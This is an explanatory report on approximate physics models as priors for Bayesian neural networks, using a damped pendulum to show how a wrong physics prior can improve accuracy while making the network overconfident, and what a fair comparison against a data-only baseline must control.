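# Approximate physics models as priors for Bayesian neural networks: effects on accuracy and calibration

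## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what would make it reliable?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs match a set of measurements. An ordinary network ends training with one value for each weight and gives one answer for each input. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, so it gives a distribution of answers, which is wider where the data leave more uncertainty. This spread is useful to engineers and scientists because they often have few measurements, and acting on a confident wrong answer can be expensive. They usually also have a physics model of the system, which they can build into the prior, the distribution over networks before any data come in. Most physics models are only roughly right, though, and it is not obvious that using a rough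 model in the prior does more good than harm.

A pendulum shows the problem in miniature. The textbook equation for its angle $\theta$ is

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \omega_0^2 \sin\theta = 0,$$

where $\omega_0$ sets the period. A pendulum that obeyed it would swing to the same height forever. Real ones lose energy to friction in the pivot and to air drag, and the arm may bend; *Constructing Neural Network-Based Models for Simulating Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out that adding such effects takes time and never guarantees that the list is complete. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, simulated a pendulum with one extra term, a damping force $\alpha\, d\theta/dt$, with a period of six seconds and $\alpha = 0.2$. At those values the largest angle a small swing reaches shrinks by about 45% every period.

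Suppose someone measures the angle a few times and wants a network to predict the rest of the motion. The measurements alone may not be enough, and the textbook equation, which ignores friction, may not be either. Yin and colleagues compared models by the logarithm of their mean squared error, where lower is better. A network with no physics scored −2.84, the frictionless equation with its period fitted to the data scored −0.14, and the full equation with friction scored −8.28. Their networks were not Bayesian, but the first two models did much worse than the third, which is the reason to combine measurements with an approximate equation.

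### From weights to predictions

Write $w$ for all the weights together, $f_w(x)$ for the output of the network with those weights at input $x$ (here, a time), and $\mathcal{D}$ for the measurements. The prior $p(w)$ states how probable each setting of the weights is before the data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ states how probable the measurements would be if the network with weights $w$ were the true pendulum. If each reading $y_i$ has a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the likelihood is a product of bell curves,

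$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\, f_w(x_i),\, \sigma^2\big),$$

and a network whose curve misses even one reading by $5\sigma$ pays for it with a factor of about four in a million. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over networks after the data:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

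To predict the reading $y_*$ at a new time $x_*$, a BNN averages over every network in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

In practice, one draws a finite number of networks from the posterior and pools their predictions. For the pendulum, a hundred networks would give a hundred curves that all pass close to the same few readings but spread apart at later times.

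The width of the predictive distribution has two parts. With constant reading error,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{w\mid\mathcal{D}}\big[f_w(x_*)\big].$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty from noise, called aleatoric uncertainty. If the camera reads angles to within half a degree, a thousand more readings will not make the next one more precise. The variance across networks measures uncertainty from lack of data, called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as readings fill the gaps. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) notes that the border between the two depends on the model. For example, a die roll is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion. Similarly, a draught in the room is noise to a network that receives only the time, but the network could learn the draught's effect if it also received the air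 speed.

Both terms are calculated as if the prior and the likelihood were correct. Haußmann and colleagues therefore list misspecification, an error in the modelling assumptions, as a separate source of uncertainty that remains no matter how much data is collected. An equation that omits friction has this kind of error, which the variance formula does not include.

### How to approximate a posterior

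None of these integrals has a closed form for a realistic network, so every BNN in use relies on an approximation. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier, 2024) uses a small test network with one input, one output and four hidden layers of 50 units. Even this network has 7,801 weights, so $p(\mathcal{D})$ is an integral over 7,801 dimensions.

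Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is $-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \log p(w)$, so that probable networks lie in the valleys. The sampler gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a number of steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. Given enough steps, the accepted positions are draws from the true posterior, so researchers use HMC as the reference for methods that need less computation. Each step needs a gradient over the whole dataset, which has long limited HMC to small problems. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling methods in general are no longer as slow as their reputation suggests, and that once ordinary training has found a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as that training did.

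Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. This is fast, but independent Gaussians cannot represent weights that vary together.

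A deep ensemble is simpler still. The method trains the same network perhaps 10 to 50 times from different random starting weights and estimates uncertainty from how much the resulting predictions differ. A plain ensemble has no prior, so it cannot include physics through one. Sommer and Rügamer consider it a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Anchored ensembles, which Ghorbanian and colleagues build on, restore the prior by pulling each network towards its own random draw from it.

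Particle methods train a set of networks jointly. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) describes one such method, Stein variational gradient descent, alongside several alternatives. Each Stein update moves the networks towards high posterior probability and also pushes them apart so that they do not collapse onto one another. This repulsion can act on the weights or on the predictions. Repulsion between predictions is the more direct way to keep a useful spread, because very different weights can produce nearly the same curve.

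### How a physics model can be approximate

Statisticians start by assuming that a physics model is wrong somewhere. *A Statistician's Overview of Mechanistic-Informed Modeling* (Wikle, North and colleagues, 2025) uses different symbols for the true process and the model's version of it, to keep them distinct. A simplified or quick-to-run physics model with systematic errors is usually called a low-fidelity model. It can be wrong in several ways, with different consequences for a prior.

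The mildest case is a correct equation with wrong parameters. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a motor-driven pendulum whose mass, length, moment of inertia and motor constant are uncertain. An engineer can usually give a plausible range for each. Drawing values from those ranges and solving the equation for each set of values produces a family of possible motions that includes the right one.

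Missing terms are worse, because no choice of parameters makes up for them. Rothfuss and colleagues leave drag, friction and motor dynamics out of their pendulum equation, so every curve in the resulting family lacks these effects. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) reports that even a small omission can reduce accuracy. On a simulated double pendulum, a network built on frictionless mechanics matched the best alternatives when there was no friction, but was already losing accuracy at 5% of the realistic friction level. At the full level, its predicted path diverged from the true one after 1.59 seconds, compared with 3.28 seconds for a generic network without mechanics and 4.16 seconds for one that could represent energy loss.

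Coarse resolution causes computational error. A simulator solves its equation in time steps or over a grid, and larger steps require less computation but are less accurate. The simplest stepping rule, Euler's method, multiplies the size of a small oscillation by $\sqrt{1+\omega_0^2h^2}$ at every step of length $h$. For the six-second pendulum and steps of a tenth of a second, the simulated swing grows by about 39% each period, although the pendulum equation conserves energy.

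Finally, the modeller may know the physics of only one part of the system. Yin and colleagues studied two quantities that spread through space and react with each other, but included only the spreading in the physics model. When they fitted this incomplete model to data, its estimates of the spreading rates were off by 67.6% on average, because the fitting adjusted those rates to compensate for the missing reactions.

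The discrepancy is what remains after the physics model has done its best. If $f(x)$ is the true behaviour and $g(x,\phi)$ the physics model with parameters $\phi$, then

$$\delta(x) = f(x) - g(x,\phi^*),$$

where $\phi^*$ is the parameter setting that predicts best. A model whose only fault is wrong parameters has zero discrepancy, since the right parameters would remove the error. The frictionless pendulum has a discrepancy that grows as the real swing dies down. The best-predicting parameters need not be the physically true ones, either. Fitted to the damped pendulum, the frictionless equation got the period wrong by 13.2%, while for small swings friction of that strength changes the true period by only about half a percent.

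### Accuracy and calibration

A reliable network has to be accurate, with predictions close to the truth, and calibrated, with stated uncertainty that matches the errors it actually makes. Four quantities measure this. For $N$ test points with true values $y_i$, predicted means $\mu_i$ and stated standard deviations $s_i$, and with Gaussian 90% intervals $\mu_i \pm 1.645\,s_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (y_i-\mu_i)^2}$$

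$$\mathrm{coverage} = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : |y_i-\mu_i| \le 1.645\,s_i\}$$

$$\mathrm{width} = \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i 2\times 1.645\,s_i$$

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i \Big[\tfrac12\ln(2\pi s_i^2) + \dfrac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2s_i^2}\Big]$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error and NLL is the negative log-likelihood; lower is better for both. The example below uses the damped pendulum, released at 20 degrees, and gives the size of the angle at its next five turning points. The true values come from the equation with friction and are rounded to whole degrees. The predictions are invented for a network that has readings from only the first swings, and the later ones drift back towards those for a pendulum that keeps swinging to the same height.

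| Time (s) | True (°) | Predicted (°) | Stated s.d. (°) | 90% interval (°) | Inside? | NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 13.4 to 16.6 | yes | 0.92 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 10.4 to 13.6 | yes | 1.42 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 to 10.6 | yes | 1.42 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.7 to 11.3 | yes | 2.11 |
| 15 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4.7 to 11.3 | no | 3.61 |

The squared errors add up to 22, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{22/5} = 2.10$ degrees. Four of five true values lie inside their intervals, a coverage of 80% where the network promised 90%. The mean width is 4.61 degrees and the mean NLL is 1.90, with more than a third of the total coming from the single miss at 15 seconds. Rescaling the stated standard deviations, with the predictions left alone, brings out what each number responds to:

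| Stated s.d. | RMSE (°) | Coverage | Width (°) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halved | 2.10 | 20% | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| as given | 2.10 | 80% | 4.61 | 1.90 |
| doubled | 2.10 | 100% | 9.21 | 2.06 |

RMSE does not depend on the stated uncertainty. Coverage shows that the halved version is badly overconfident, with intervals too narrow for its errors, but uselessly wide intervals can reach full coverage, so interval width must be reported too. NLL penalises both overconfidence and excessive uncertainty. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average no stated distribution scores better than the true one. Its value on its own means little because it depends on the units. Changing degrees to radians would lower every NLL here by about 4, so only differences on the same test data are worth comparing.

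Five points are far too few to judge calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated network's 90% intervals would miss at least one of five independent points 41% of the time. Checking only one interval level is also a weak test. Psaros, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning*, compare expected and observed proportions at many levels and report the root-mean-square gap. Intervals for noisy test readings must include the reading error, but intervals for the true angle must not.

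Average coverage can also hide where a model is unreliable. In the table, coverage is perfect for the first three swings and 50% for the last two. Haußmann and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-dimensional regression test of four methods, including a BNN. All four came close to their stated coverage inside the range of the training data but departed from it clearly once the test included points outside that range. Where there are no data, predictions depend mainly on the model's assumptions, and in a BNN many of those assumptions are part of the prior.

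### Why the standard prior carries no knowledge of the system

The usual prior draws every weight independently from the same Gaussian with mean zero. This is convenient, but it contains no information about the pendulum's motion. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) observes that weights have no intuitive interpretation. None of the 7,801 numbers in a small network is the length of the arm or the strength of the friction, so we can't encode the knowledge that the period is about six seconds in any particular weight. Flipping the sign of every weight in the last layer turns the network's curve upside down, and the zero-mean prior gives both versions the same probability. Before any data, a swing to the left at a given moment is therefore as probable as a swing to the right, and the average prediction is that the pendulum hangs still.

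The prior still favours some curves over others, though only by accident. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew random networks with two, four and eight layers from a standard Gaussian prior. The curves flattened towards horizontal lines as the networks got deeper.

Sommer and Rügamer defend the default Gaussian prior, citing recent BNNs that achieve state-of-the-art performance with it and suggesting that it may usefully regularise large networks. Cheng and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with three other standard shapes (Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) on three image-classification benchmarks and saw little change, while the choice of approximation method mattered much more. But those benchmarks supply tens of thousands of labelled images, and a prior matters most when data are few. Also, none of the four shapes contains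 any information about the system, so comparing them could show little about how much such information helps.

People know how a pendulum moves, and this is knowledge about the function the network should compute. Ghorbanian and colleagues argue that engineering knowledge in general comes as low-fidelity models or related datasets, which a zero-mean Gaussian on the weights cannot express. A physics-informed prior tries to express this knowledge by making networks that agree with a physics model more probable before any data arrive. Some versions do this by shaping the distribution over weights. Others, called functional priors, are defined directly over the functions the network can compute. The natural comparison for either is a data-only baseline, the same Bayesian network trained without the physics model. A prior based on the textbook pendulum would favour curves that swing with a steady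 period, which the baseline has to learn from a handful of readings. Because the textbook model ignores friction, the prior would also favour curves that never lose height.

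## What does Bayes' rule do with a prior that is confident and partly wrong?

When a physics-informed prior differs from the readings, Bayes' rule weights one against the other. When only one number is being estimated, the weighting has an exact formula, which shows when a wrong physics model still improves accuracy and when it makes the stated uncertainty false.

### One angle, measured several times

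Let $f$ be the pendulum's true angle at one chosen moment and $g$ the angle that the physics model predicts, so that the model is off by $d = f - g$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on $g$ with standard deviation $t$. This $t$ is the prior scale, and a small value means high trust in the physics. An experimenter repeats the swing $n$ times and reads the angle each time with noise variance $s^2$, so the average reading $\bar y$ has variance $s^2/n$. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a Gaussian posterior with mean $\hat f$ and variance $V$:

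$$\hat f = a\,\bar y + (1-a)\,g, \qquad V = a\,\frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}.$$

The weight on the data, $a$, is near 0 for a tight prior and few readings, and near 1 for a loose prior or many readings.

The error of the posterior mean is $a(\bar y - f) - (1-a)d$. Squaring it and averaging over the noise gives the expected squared error,

$$E = a^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-a)^2 d^2.$$

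The first term is variance, which the prior reduces, and the second is squared bias, which the prior introduces. The data alone would have an error of $s^2/n$. The prior therefore helps when $(1-a)^2d^2 < (1-a^2)\,s^2/n$, and putting in the value of $a$ turns this into

$$d^2 < 2t^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, trace this break-even condition to a 1994 paper by Samaniego and Reneau and write it in terms of $a$. They stress that some prior scale makes any prediction $g$ useful, however bad, and that the prior loses only if it is both far off and held too firmly.

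Calibration is stricter. Dividing the actual squared error by the stated variance gives

$$\frac{E}{V} = a + (1-a)\,\frac{d^2}{t^2},$$

a weighted average of 1 and $d^2/t^2$. It equals 1 exactly when $d^2 = t^2$, that is, when the prior scale matches the real size of the model's error. The same choice of $t$ also gives the lowest possible $E$, so in this simple case the best-calibrated prior is the most accurate one. The modeller needs to know only how large the error is, and not its direction.

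Between the two conditions lies a range of errors,

$$t^2 < d^2 < 2t^2 + \frac{s^2}{n},$$

in which the physics makes the prediction more accurate and the model overconfident at the same time. The range is never empty, and relative to $t^2$ it is widest when readings are few and trust in the physics is high. Those are the circumstances in which a physics-informed prior is most attractive.

The table compares three ways to use $n = 4$ readings with $s = 1$ degree and a physics prediction that is off by $d = 0.4$ degrees. The last column is the expected NLL of the true angle.

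| | Squared error | Stated variance | Coverage of 95% interval | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 95% | 0.73 |
| Prior with $t = 0.1$ | 0.148 | 0.0096 | almost 0% | 6.31 |
| Prior with $t = 0.4$ | 0.098 | 0.098 | 97% | 0.26 |

With $t = 0.1$ the data receive less than 4% of the weight. Squared error is still about 40% lower than with the data alone, because four noisy readings give a less accurate estimate than a physics model that is off by 0.4 degrees. But the 95% interval extends only 0.19 degrees either side of its centre, which is on average 0.38 degrees from the true angle. For the interval to contain the true angle, noise would have to shift the centre by ten times the standard deviation that noise gives it. The NLL is therefore far worse than with the data alone.

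With $t = 0.4$, the stated variance equals the squared error. Coverage is 97% instead of 95% because this match does not guarantee 95% coverage for a single value of $d$. Coverage would average exactly 95% over many quantities whose errors $d$ followed the prior's bell curve.

Human guesses can also improve accuracy while harming calibration. Neath and Langenfeld use an experiment in which Samaniego asked 99 students to guess what share of the pages in *Of Human Bondage* begin with a word of six or more letters, and to choose how much weight a sample of ten pages should get against their guess. The true share was 30%. For 88 students, combining the guess with the sample gave a lower expected squared error than the sample alone. Neath and Langenfeld then scored 95% intervals with a penalty for width and for the distance by which an interval misses. On that score, 90 students did better than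 the sample alone, but 14 of the 90 had intervals with less than 95% coverage. The student with the lowest coverage, 69%, guessed 11% and gave the sample a weight of 0.30. In the notation above, that student had $t^2 = 0.009$, $d^2 = 0.036$ and a break-even point of 0.039, just inside the range where accuracy improves and calibration fails.

### From one angle to a whole curve

A network has to predict the angle at times when nobody measured it. The simplest functional prior for this is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Suppose the prior says that the true curve is the physics prediction plus an unknown discrepancy with standard deviation $t$, and that the discrepancies at times $x$ and $x'$ have correlation

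$$\rho = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The correlation length $\ell$ is the time over which the modeller expects the physics model's error to stay similar. Readings at time $x_1$, with weight $a$ as before, change the prediction at another time $x_*$ by $a\rho\,(\bar y - g(x_1))$ and its stated variance to $t^2(1 - a\rho^2)$.

Far from the data, $\rho$ is close to zero, so the prediction is the physics prediction, the predictive variance is $t^2$, and the squared error is $d^2$ at that time. More readings at $x_1$ do not change this. Calibration there is therefore the calibration of the prior, and the 95% intervals have the correct coverage only if the physics model's errors are about as large as $t$. A data-only baseline has the same problem because it also falls back on its prior. If that prior's mean prediction is a pendulum hanging still, the physics prediction is more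 accurate wherever its error is smaller than the true angle.

At intermediate distances, the outcome depends on $\ell$. Suppose $t = 0.4$ and an experimenter takes 100 readings at one time, when the physics model's prediction is 0.4 degrees too low. The network must predict the angle three seconds later. The table gives the average error if the physics model's prediction is still 0.4 degrees too low at that later time, and if it is 0.4 degrees too high.

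| Correlation length | Stated s.d. (°) | Error if the discrepancy persists (°) | Error if it changes sign (°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 1 second | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a long correlation length, the readings remove nine-tenths of an error three seconds away, provided that the discrepancy persists. If the discrepancy changes sign, the correction nearly doubles the error, leaving it five times as large as the stated standard deviation. With a short correlation length, the readings correct nothing at that distance, but the stated uncertainty is realistic in both cases. The frictionless pendulum model swings too far to the left and, three seconds later, too far to the right, so its discrepancy does change sign. A modeller who assumed that the discrepancy varied slowly would therefore place too much confidence in a wrong prediction.

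One might hope to learn $\ell$ from the data. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied the usual way of doing so, which picks the value under which the observed data are most probable. They worked with a close relative of the correlation function above, and split the unknown function into components $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ of increasing fineness. With noise variance $1/n$ in each component, the posterior gives the data on component $i$ a weight of

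$$\frac{n}{n + c\,e^{i/c}},$$

where a larger $c$ means a shorter correlation length. For $n = 1000$, the data on the tenth component get a weight of 96% if $c = 5$ and 4% if $c = 1$. Too long a correlation length therefore removes real detail from the prediction and also removes the uncertainty about that detail. Hadji and Szábo proved that the standard estimate of $c$ is too small for a large class of functions whose components fade at a steady power-law rate. For these, the probability that the 95% posterior region contains the true function tends to zero as data accumulate. Widening the region by a factor that grows with $\log n$ repairs the coverage for a broad class of functions, and for extremely smooth functions a constant factor is enough. Their simulations showed the same failure in ordinary regression with small samples.

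### When more data correct a wrong prior

When estimating a single number, enough data always overcome the prior's error, but the estimate can be poor until then. With $d = 0.4$, $s = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the break-even condition becomes $0.16 < 0.02 + 1/n$, which holds only up to $n = 7$.

| Readings | Squared error, data alone | Squared error with prior | Stated variance | Coverage of 95% interval |
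|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.0093 | almost 0% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.0093 | almost 0% |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0425 | 0.0050 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00215 | 0.00091 | 78.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.000100 | 0.000114 | 0.000099 | 93% |

The harm is worst at a little over 100 readings, where the squared error is more than four times that of an estimate from the data alone. It then fades as more readings come in, which statisticians describe as the data washing out the prior. With a looser prior, one where $2t^2 > d^2$ (here, a prior scale above about 0.28), the break-even condition holds for every $n$, so the prior never does harm on average.

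The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to models with a fixed number of parameters. Under mild conditions on the prior, its influence vanishes as data accumulate, and posterior intervals reach their stated coverage. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, point out that no such theorem covers unknown functions in general. A function has infinitely many components, and at any sample size the prior still determines the finer ones. They use a prior whose variance for component $i$ falls as $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a smoother prior. If each component has noise variance $1/n$, the data outweigh the prior only up to about component $n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is component 21 when $\alpha = 1$ but only component 3 when $\alpha = 3$. With a hundred times more data, the boundary for $\alpha = 3$ moves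 only to component 7.

Suppose the truth is as rough as a typical draw from the $\alpha = 1$ prior. Its tenth component then has a typical size of about 0.03, while the $\alpha = 3$ prior gives that component a standard deviation of 0.0003. Even with $n = 10{,}000$, the data on this component get a weight of only 0.1% under the smoother prior. Knapik and colleagues proved that a prior smoother than the truth can drive coverage to zero even with unlimited data, whereas a rougher one gives conservative intervals of roughly the right size. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013) describes this asymmetry as the main message of the earlier literature. Although a BNN has finitely many weights, one with thousands of weights and a few dozen readings is much closer to this infinite-dimensional setting than to the finite-dimensional setting of the Bernstein–von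 Mises theorem. It is therefore safer for a physics-informed prior to make the discrepancy too rough than too smooth.

A hard constraint never washes out. Setting $t = 0$ makes $a = 0$, so the readings cannot change the prediction. In the example above, such a prior beats the data alone only up to $n = 6$, because its squared error stays at 0.16 however many readings are added. Its stated variance is zero throughout.

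The constraint does the same damage when the equation has a free parameter, but the damage is harder to see. In *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, Fock (2026) simulated heat spreading along a rod as the sum of three wave shapes that faded with diffusion rates of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, then fitted an equation that allows only one rate. The estimate settled at 0.0070, about 30% below the dominant wave's rate of 0.010, and the error stayed about that large at every noise level he tested. A simple curve fit and networks with 49 and 241 parameters all gave the same value. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true value, the best setting of a wrong model, which the estimate approaches as data are added. A Bayesian fit of the same equation would also produce a posterior that narrows around 0.0070 with every new reading, even though that value is wrong.

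Fock's wrong equation was hard to detect from its predictions, because their error was smaller than the noise once the noise reached 7% of the signal. Refitting on successive quarters of the time window showed the problem more clearly. The estimated rate drifted by 27% of its nominal value, which would not happen with a correct equation. When he gave each wave its own rate, the fit recovered all three almost exactly. Keeping the wrong equation and adding a learned discrepancy term left the rate 16.5% off.

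Training loss does not reliably reveal wrong physics either. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studied networks trained with a penalty for violating an equation, using the flow in a box with a moving lid. Some networks were deliberately given the wrong Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and they learned the flow for that wrong value. In one setting a 50% error raised the final loss, but in another the loss was lower than with the correct number (0.0063 against 0.0075).

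### Bias and variance when the equation is wrong

Recent theory extends the one-angle calculation to whole models. It concerns accuracy only, since each result describes the error of one best-fitting curve. The usual set-up minimises the mean squared misfit to the data plus $\lambda$ times the squared violation of the equation, so $\lambda$ plays the part of trust in the physics. For a network with weights $\theta$, Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation*, derive the approximate squared error on a new reading:

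$$\kappa_0\Big(1 + \frac{d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\lambda)}{N}\Big) + \lambda^2\, b^{\top}(Q+\lambda H)^{+}\,Q\,(Q+\lambda H)^{+}\,b.$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the noise variance and $N$ the number of readings. The matrix $Q$ measures how strongly the weights affect the network's output, and $H$ measures how strongly they affect its violation of the equation. The superscript $+$ marks a generalised inverse. The effective dimension $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ counts the directions in which the weights can still vary freely, and it shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The vector $b$ is the pull of the wrong equation on the weights at their true values. The bias term grows as $\lambda^2$ at first, then levels off because a network that already satisfies the wrong equation cannot satisfy it more closely.

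With a single quantity, $Q = H = 1$ and $b$ has size $|d|$. Leaving out the noise in the new reading itself, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{s^2/n}{(1+\lambda)^2} + \frac{\lambda^2 d^2}{(1+\lambda)^2},$$

which is the earlier expression for $E$ with $\lambda = s^2/(n t^2)$. Otchere and Shields conclude that strict enforcement is best when noise dominates and the levelled-off bias is small. The one-quantity case suggests reading this as a limit. The best value there is $\lambda = s^2/(n d^2)$, which is finite unless the physics is exact. With four readings and $d = 0.4$, strict enforcement gives an error of 0.16, which beats the 0.25 of the data alone but is well above the 0.098 of the best $\lambda$. For networks the formula is also only a local approximation, since it rests on a Taylor expansion around the true weights, and $b$ is usually unknown.

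Because $\lambda = s^2/(n t^2)$, $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$ when the prior scale $t$ is fixed, so Bayes' rule automatically gives the physics less weight as data arrive. Holding $\lambda$ fixed instead amounts to shrinking $t$ as data arrive, and the bias then never disappears.

Marcondes (2025), in *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, reaches a matching conclusion for models that are linear in their coefficients. One of his examples is the harmonic oscillator, which describes small swings of a frictionless pendulum. A model built from ten frequencies has 21 coefficients, and the equation leaves only two of them free. With the correct equation, the error bound falls from order $\sqrt{21/n}$ to order $\sqrt{2/n}$, a reduction of about 70%. With a wrong equation, the bound improves on the data-only bound only while the excess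 violation is below order $1/n$. The excess violation is how much worse the true curve fits the equation than the best curve in the model class does. For any fixed error, the physics therefore stops improving the bound as $n$ grows, and $\lambda$ must go to zero for the estimate to converge to the truth. A soft penalty can do as well as a hard constraint up to a constant factor, but if the equation is wrong, $\lambda$ must also stay below a ceiling that depends on the unknown size of the violation.

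This conclusion is less favorable to the prior than the one-angle result, in which the ideal prior scale helps at every sample size. The two differ mostly because an order-of-magnitude bound is too coarse to show small gains. With $d = 0.4$ and the ideal $t$, the prior cuts the squared error by 61% at four readings but by only 6% at 100.

When the unknown is a whole function, the benefit of approximate physics can last longer. *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) analyses a deliberately simple physical law, that the function is constant. If the law is exact, the squared error falls roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of readings. If the law is only approximate, the error falls as $n^{-2/3}$, the same rate as without physics, but the bound is multiplied by the size of the violation. A nearly correct law therefore keeps a constant-factor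 advantage, because data alone determine a function more slowly than they determine a few coefficients. In simulations with up to 10,000 readings, the fitted exponents were −1.02 for a constant truth and −0.77 for a truth that varied slightly. The theorem again sets the penalty using the true size of the violation, and the paper suggests cross-validation as a practical substitute.

For comparison, *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where exact knowledge of a linear equation can improve the rate at which prediction error falls from $n^{-1/4}$ to as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of readings. At the fastest rate, halving the error takes four times as many readings instead of sixteen.

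## What must a fair comparison hold equal?

A short calculation shows whether an approximate physics model improves the prediction of a single angle, but for a neural network researchers have to run an experiment. They usually train one network with the physics and one without it, then compare the networks' errors. The difference measures the value of the physics only if the networks are otherwise alike, which is difficult to arrange.

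### What has to match

Both networks need the same training data, including any data used to build the physics model. Yang, Chen and Patelli (2025), in *Verification of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the stress and displacement of a loaded beam from 10 to 500 simulated cases. One network had no physics, one had the exact beam equations, and one had a "partial" physics model, a regression fitted to 50 simulated cases. At the smallest training size, the partial-physics network drew on up to 60 cases and the data-only network on 10. With few data, the partial-physics network predicted best, better even than the network with the exact equations. Yang and colleagues suggest that a moderate constraint leaves the network useful flexibility, but the 50 extra cases could explain the result equally well. A fair test would give all 60 cases to the data-only network,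 or fit the partial physics model to the same 10.

Both networks must also use the same inference method. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted the same networks to 500 noisy readings of a wavy curve, once with HMC and once with mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian. HMC had lower errors at every width they tried, but it understated the uncertainty about the curve much more. If a physics-informed network used HMC and its baseline used mean-field inference, the physics-informed network could look more accurate and more overconfident even if the physics had no effect.

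An architecture shared by both networks can suit one better than the other. It is therefore safer to report two comparisons, one in which both networks have the same layers and widths and one in which each uses the architecture that works best for it.

Tuning effort matters because trying more settings lowers the best error by luck alone. If a network's RMSE varies by 5% from one random start to the next, the best of ten equally good settings will look about 7.7% better than a typical one. A researcher who tries ten scales for the physics prior and runs the baseline once would therefore find a gain that does not exist. The data-only prior also has a scale, which needs the same search, using validation data kept separate from the final test data.

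A fair comparison should count the simulator runs used to build the physics prior as part of its compute. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much this kind of accounting can matter. They re-examined the best-known application of the Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to solve a family of equations. It was 440 times faster than a standard solver per query, but only about 1.5 times faster when they included the computation needed to produce its training data and train it. The computing time that a physics-informed prior uses for simulations could instead give the baseline a larger ensemble or a longer HMC run.

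### What each baseline isolates

A physics-informed BNN differs from the simplest alternatives in several ways at once, so a single baseline cannot show which difference mattered.

| Baseline | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|
| Data-only BNN | Adding the physics helped |
| Physics alone | The readings and the network improved on the physics |
| Physics with fitted parameters | The network corrected more than wrong parameter values |
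| Physics output as an extra input | A prior uses the physics better than an ordinary input does |
| Physics plus learned remainder | The prior does more than centre predictions on the physics |
| Gaussian process | A neural network was worth using |
| Deep ensemble | Bayesian inference over the weights was worth its cost |
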